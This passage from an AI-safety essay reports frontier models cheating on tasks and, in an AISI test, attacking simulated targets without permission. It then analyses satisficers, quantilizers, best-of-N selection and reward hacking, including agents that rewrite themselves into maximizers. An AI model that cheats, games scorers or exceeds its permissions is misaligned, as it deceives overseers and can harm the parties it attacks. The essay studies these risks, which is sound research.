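GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, so a strong model doesn't necessarily cheat often. GPT-6.2 Astra could presumably have found most of the shortcuts that Gemini 3.8 Flash took. If so, the models differ in which shortcuts they use rather than in which they can find. The seven lowest scores are all from OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that each company's training matters a great deal. But a stronger model may also cheat less because it can do more of the tasks properly, or seem to cheat less because it is better at recognizing a test or hiding what it did. The tracker's scores alone can't distinguish between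 these explanations.

Even a low rate can lead to many cases of cheating when a model does many tasks. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, it would cheat at least once in 55% of batches of 100 tasks.

Another test found the opposite trend among OpenAI's models. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models simulated cybersecurity tests and recorded whether they attacked targets without permission. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's table, did this more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such actions, to measure what the model would attempt without them. OpenAI may have reduced this behaviour in GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still exceed its permissions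 in a cybersecurity test. Running both versions through both tests would help distinguish these explanations.

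## Satisficers, quantilizers and other limited optimizers

If searching hard turns up shortcuts that designers don't want, they can build agents that search less hard. Researchers call this mild optimization, meaning that the agent pursues a goal well enough without pushing it to the extreme. Every such design leaves the agent's choice partly open, so its behaviour depends on which options it can reach and how often it comes up with each one.

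### Stopping at a good option

Satisficing, the oldest of these designs, began as a description of people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people do the calculations that economists' theories of perfect choice require. He proposed that they often examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he wrote that organisms "satisfice" and do not, in general, optimize.

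Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for a clearly winning line, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions. But he also noticed that this makes a player hard to predict. If several moves force checkmate, the player takes whichever comes to mind first, and we have no theory of the order in which moves come to mind.

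Wider reach makes this problem worse. Suppose one option in 1,000 passes a satisficer's threshold. If the agent can reach 10,000 options, 10 are acceptable. If it can reach 10 million, 10,000 are. What it does then depends on how it searches:

- If it searches in a random order, it stops after roughly 1,000 options in both cases, but the effective number of chosen solutions rises from 10 to 10,000.
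- If it always searches in the same order, it makes the same choice every time, though an observer who doesn't know the order can't predict which.
- If it looks at the most promising options first, as a strong chess player does, its first candidate may be one of the best of the 10 million. The threshold then makes no difference, and the satisficer acts like a maximizer.

A larger number of acceptable options doesn't necessarily increase the danger. If 1% of them are harmful and the search order is random, the chance of choosing a harmful one averages 1% regardless of how many there are. The chance is higher if harmful options come up early, for instance because a shortcut is quicker to find than a legitimate solution.

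Simon's own satisficer raises its threshold or considers fewer options when good options are easy to find. If the threshold rose until only one option in a million passed, the agent with 10 million options would again have 10 acceptable ones. Simon expected such adjustments to leave an almost unique solution.

He illustrated a rational threshold with someone selling a house, who should refuse any offer below the average price they could expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $100,000 to $200,000, and the seller must accept the last one. The seller should hold out for $150,000 with one more offer to come, $162,500 with two, and about $186,000 with ten. A satisficer that sets its threshold sensibly therefore raises it as more options come within reach, and becomes more like a maximizer. A designer who wants it to stay mild has to keep the threshold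 fixed and accept that its choices will be harder to predict.

A satisficer needs only enough variety to find one acceptable option. Once it has found one, more variety doesn't help it meet its threshold and can introduce new dangers.

### Whether a satisficer would turn into a maximizer

One of those dangers is that the new options include becoming a different kind of agent. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an agent that accepts any plan expected to produce at least 9 paperclips, such as one with a 90% chance of making ten. A maximizer in its place would expect to make at least as many, because it always takes the choice with the highest expected number. So if some complicated plan would satisfy the agent, turning itself into a maximizer would too. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, this may be simpler than working out the plan.

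Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that a satisficer often won't be above its threshold, since an agent content to stay as it was would never get anything done. His argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, which is weaker than the title's claim that it wants to become one. When thousands of options are acceptable, how often the agent chooses to become a maximizer depends on its search order, and a weak agent that can't rewrite itself doesn't have that option.

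A commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer with a threshold of 9, she knows she would take the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she became a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and her expected total would rise to 9. Others replied that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse without rewriting itself, but it would then behave just as a maximizer would.

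Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it meets any threshold of up to 10 expected paperclips. If we instead cap the number of paperclips at 9 before taking the average, the gamble is worth almost nothing. But an agent that tries to make this capped average as high as possible is a maximizer with a limited goal. Armstrong warns that it might recount its paperclips obsessively, because each count makes it slightly surer that it has enough.

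A satisficer could also build a separate maximizer, which might keep going after the satisficer reached its threshold, so banning self-modification wouldn't be enough. Using a threshold also doesn't remove the general tendency to keep options open, since Turner and Tadepalli's theorems cover agents that use one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits how far an agent can depart from behaviour that its designers trust. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked), the trusted distribution might describe how likely a person would be to take each action. The agent then works as follows:

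1. Rank the actions by expected score.
2. Keep the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, counted by probability.
3. Pick at random from what is left, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. An action wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the kept probabilities add up to q and dividing by q makes them add up to 1. An action below the cut has Q(a) = 0. If the cut runs through an action, only part of its probability counts. So in every case

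Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c]/q

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution, and this holds even if nobody knows what the costs are. The quantilizer also has the highest expected score of any agent that obeys the same cap on each action's probability, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before moving on to worse ones.

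The table shows the highest possible probability that a quantilizer takes a harmful action.

| Trusted probability of the action | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks best, a maximizer always takes it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten best-looking apples, so it takes the rotten one 10% of the time.

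MIRI argues that a quantilizer can also avoid the objection to satisficers, because people rarely respond to a task by building a maximizer. This assumption was safer in 2015 than it is now. As people hand more of their work to AI agents, delegation becomes more probable under an accurate model of human behaviour.

### Limits of the bound

The cap restricts good actions as well as bad ones. If the trusted distribution would produce the key idea for a great discovery once in a trillion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will produce it at most once in a billion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization for a similar reason, predicting that they would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution and reduce its performance too much.

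The bound also applies to each choice separately, so small risks add up over many choices. If an agent quantilizes ten successive steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of steps can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans would limit that factor to 10, but the agent would have to compare whole plans in advance.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the guarantee's assumption about costs. The guarantee still holds if actions can have hidden benefits up to some limit, but it fails if there is no limit. Suppose 1% of trusted actions do 1,000 units of hidden harm and another 1% do 1,000 units of hidden good. The average hidden cost is zero, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only the harmful actions. Without a limit on hidden benefits, only copying the trusted distribution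 has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts at three simulated tasks. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the real goal in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer setting on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

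The KL penalty in RLHF is similar in that it also keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself. But it limits an average over all actions rather than the increase in each action's probability. Raising one action's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9 but takes that action at most 0.1% of the time. *MONA* (2025) argues more broadly that this kind of distance isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is. This criticism also applies to quantilizers, because their bound depends on the assumption that harmful actions are rare.

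### When the proposals widen or collapse

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. A language model that proposes actions could supply one, and the bound would then depend on how varied its proposals are.

Suppose a designer chooses q = 0.001 because the proposer generates a harmful action once in a million tries. The quantilizer then takes that action with probability at most 0.001. If a more capable proposer generates the same action once in 10,000 tries, perhaps because it models the scoring program well enough to generate ways of tampering with it, the bound rises to 0.1. To restore the old bound, the designer would have to raise q to 0.1 and give up most of the selection for high-scoring actions.

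This calculation doesn't include the number of reachable options. Adding a million harmless proposals would make the harmful one rarer. But 100 different harmful actions, each with a probability of one in a million, have a total probability of one in 10,000. The bound can therefore weaken even if each harmful action is still very rare.

A proposer can also have too little variety. If it gives one answer 99% of the time, a batch of ten samples has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of containing an alternative. That much repetition is plausible, because post-training can greatly narrow a model's answers. The table shows how often different methods end up with the usual answer. Best of N means drawing N samples and keeping the highest-scoring one.

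| Method | Usual answer scores highest | Every alternative scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 99% | 99% |
| Best of 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100% | 90% |
| Best of 100 | 100% | 37% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

If the proposer gives the usual answer 99% of the time and that answer scores highest, it fills the whole top fraction for any q up to 0.99. The quantilizer then always gives the same answer as a maximizer, and its randomness offers no protection. If that answer has a hidden flaw, the bound still holds, but it isn't useful because the proposer was already giving the flawed answer almost every time.

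When every alternative scores higher than the usual answer, the result depends on q. At q = 0.1, the alternatives make up a tenth of the top fraction and the usual answer makes up the rest. At q = 0.01, the alternatives fill the top fraction, so the agent gives only answers that the proposer gives 1% of the time, which designers have probably examined least. This is a large improvement if the alternatives really are better, but if their scores are wrong, a 1% error rate becomes 100%, as the bound allows.

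These figures for quantilizers apply to an agent that knows the full distribution. A quantilizer that has only ten samples usually has no alternative to choose.

A quantilizer's behavior also depends on how it handles ties. Suppose all the answers score the same and q = 0.01. Carey's definition lets the agent order tied actions arbitrarily, so the agent could rank the alternatives first and never give the usual answer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead divides the probability among tied actions in proportion to the trusted distribution, which keeps the usual answer's probability at 99%.

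A quantilizer can improve on its proposer only if the proposer's answers vary, but it becomes less safe if that variety includes harmful answers. If a proposer gives nearly the same answer every time, a designer could get more variety by asking it for many answers at once. However, this changes the distribution of answers, so any evidence that harmful answers were rare in the old distribution may no longer apply.

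### Best-of-N and imperfect scores

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter by a researcher who wrote a related proposal. Best-of-N needs no further training of the proposer and has a similar bound on hidden cost. It can choose an answer a only if a appears at least once in N samples, which has probability at most N × D(a), where D(a) is the probability that the proposer gives a in one sample. So the expected hidden cost is at most N times the proposer's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

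This bound is reassuring about rare disasters. With N = 512, best-of-N chooses a one-in-a-million answer at most about 0.05% of the time. But the bound isn't useful for ordinary mistakes, because if 20% of a model's answers are wrong, it reaches 100% at N = 5.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured what happens to ordinary mistakes. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote N answers to each problem, with N up to 512, and a reward model chose one. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and BBH-Hard tests varied reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

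| Test | Reward model | Reward model with a penalty for unusual answers | Most typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

When a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from a set of samples, drawing more samples can only add options and raise the top score, but past some point the chosen answers got worse, which researchers call over-optimization. Because the reward model makes errors, the highest-scoring answer among hundreds is likely to be one whose score is too high. Bidders at an auction face the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because whoever overestimates an item most tends to win it.

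To measure how unusual an answer is, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. A large prediction error suggests an unfamiliar answer, on which the reward model is less reliable. Penalizing such answers is the opposite of novelty search. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model's scores worked best, so the scores were probably making the choices worse. The penalty would hurt when the right answer is unusual, as it was for Erdős's problem.

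Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse where the decline begins. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile on the score, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless answers that fool the scorer. The average quality of the best of N is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1)

This rises from 0.45 at N = 1 to 0.62 at N = 4, then falls to 0.52 at N = 10 and 0.07 at N = 50.

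They state a theorem that for any bounded true reward, average quality either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point, but this is too strong as stated. Suppose the bottom half of answers by score are worthless, the next 49% are good, and the top 1% are worthless tricks except for the top 0.01%, which are good. Under best-of-N, average quality is then 0.49 at N = 1, 0.92 at N = 7, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and nearly 1 at N = 100,000. The result does hold for best-of-N if true quality has at most one turning point as the score rises. Without such a condition, a stronger search can get past the tricks and find real solutions, much as a large population crosses a fitness valley.

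When there is a single peak, a designer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates the best N from a sample of answers whose true quality is known. They also use a softer version of best-of-N, which chooses each sample with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). This applies Ortega and Braun's rule to the options the model proposed. In an artificial test where the score was wrong for only the top 5% of answers, choosing λ well raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more samples. In these cases limiting optimization doesn't sacrifice performance, because more optimization would make the answers worse. The objection about lost performance applies when the score is accurate.

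Too little variety also does damage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how results depend on the proposer's coverage of good answers. If the proposer gives the best answer with probability p, their coverage number is C = 1/p, and a higher number means worse coverage. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the proposer's answers (the square root of its average squared error). For every selection method, there is some case in which it falls short of the best answer by at least

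¼ × √C × ε

If the error is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.05 when the best answer has a probability of 1%, and 0.5 when it has a probability of 0.01%. The reason is that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare answers.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N over-optimizes when N is large, and give an alternative that doesn't get worse as N grows. It rejects some samples so that its choices stay close to the proposer's distribution. Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative, because it can exclude answers that are slightly unusual but better.

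Best-of-N thus needs variety, since it can't choose a good answer that never appears. But variety also gives an imperfect score more chances to be wrong. If the proposer has collapsed and all ten samples are the same, choosing between them can't help or hurt.

### Aiming at a target

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, by Jobst Heitzig and co-authors, describes agents designed not to maximize a score. These agents have no utility function, and the paper contrasts them with quantilizers, which still use one to rank actions. An aspiration-based agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, so exceeding the target is as much a failure as falling short.

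Suppose an agent aims to produce 10 paperclips on average, and its four actions yield averages of 4, 8, 14 and 20. It can meet the target by taking the third action a third of the time and the second otherwise, since (2 × 8 + 14)/3 = 10. It can also take the first action 62.5% of the time and the last otherwise. Since both mixtures meet the target, Heitzig and co-authors would choose between them using explicit safety criteria, such as a preference for less variable results, which favours the first mixture. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the idea to several quantities at once.

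This design needs some variety in the proposed actions, because the agent must have options on both sides of the target or one that hits it exactly. If a collapsed proposer offers only the action worth 14, the agent can't meet a target of 10. A proposer that finds more actions gives the agent more to choose from when it applies the safety criteria, but it also adds harmful ways of hitting the target. A criterion that worked on four actions may fail to exclude some of the dangerous ones among 10,000.

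Unlike the maximizer with the capped goal, an aspiration-based agent gains nothing from endlessly recounting its paperclips once the expected total is 10. But like Armstrong's satisficer, it could accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, because that gamble can also have an expected value of exactly 10. A second target for how much the total varies would rule that gamble out.
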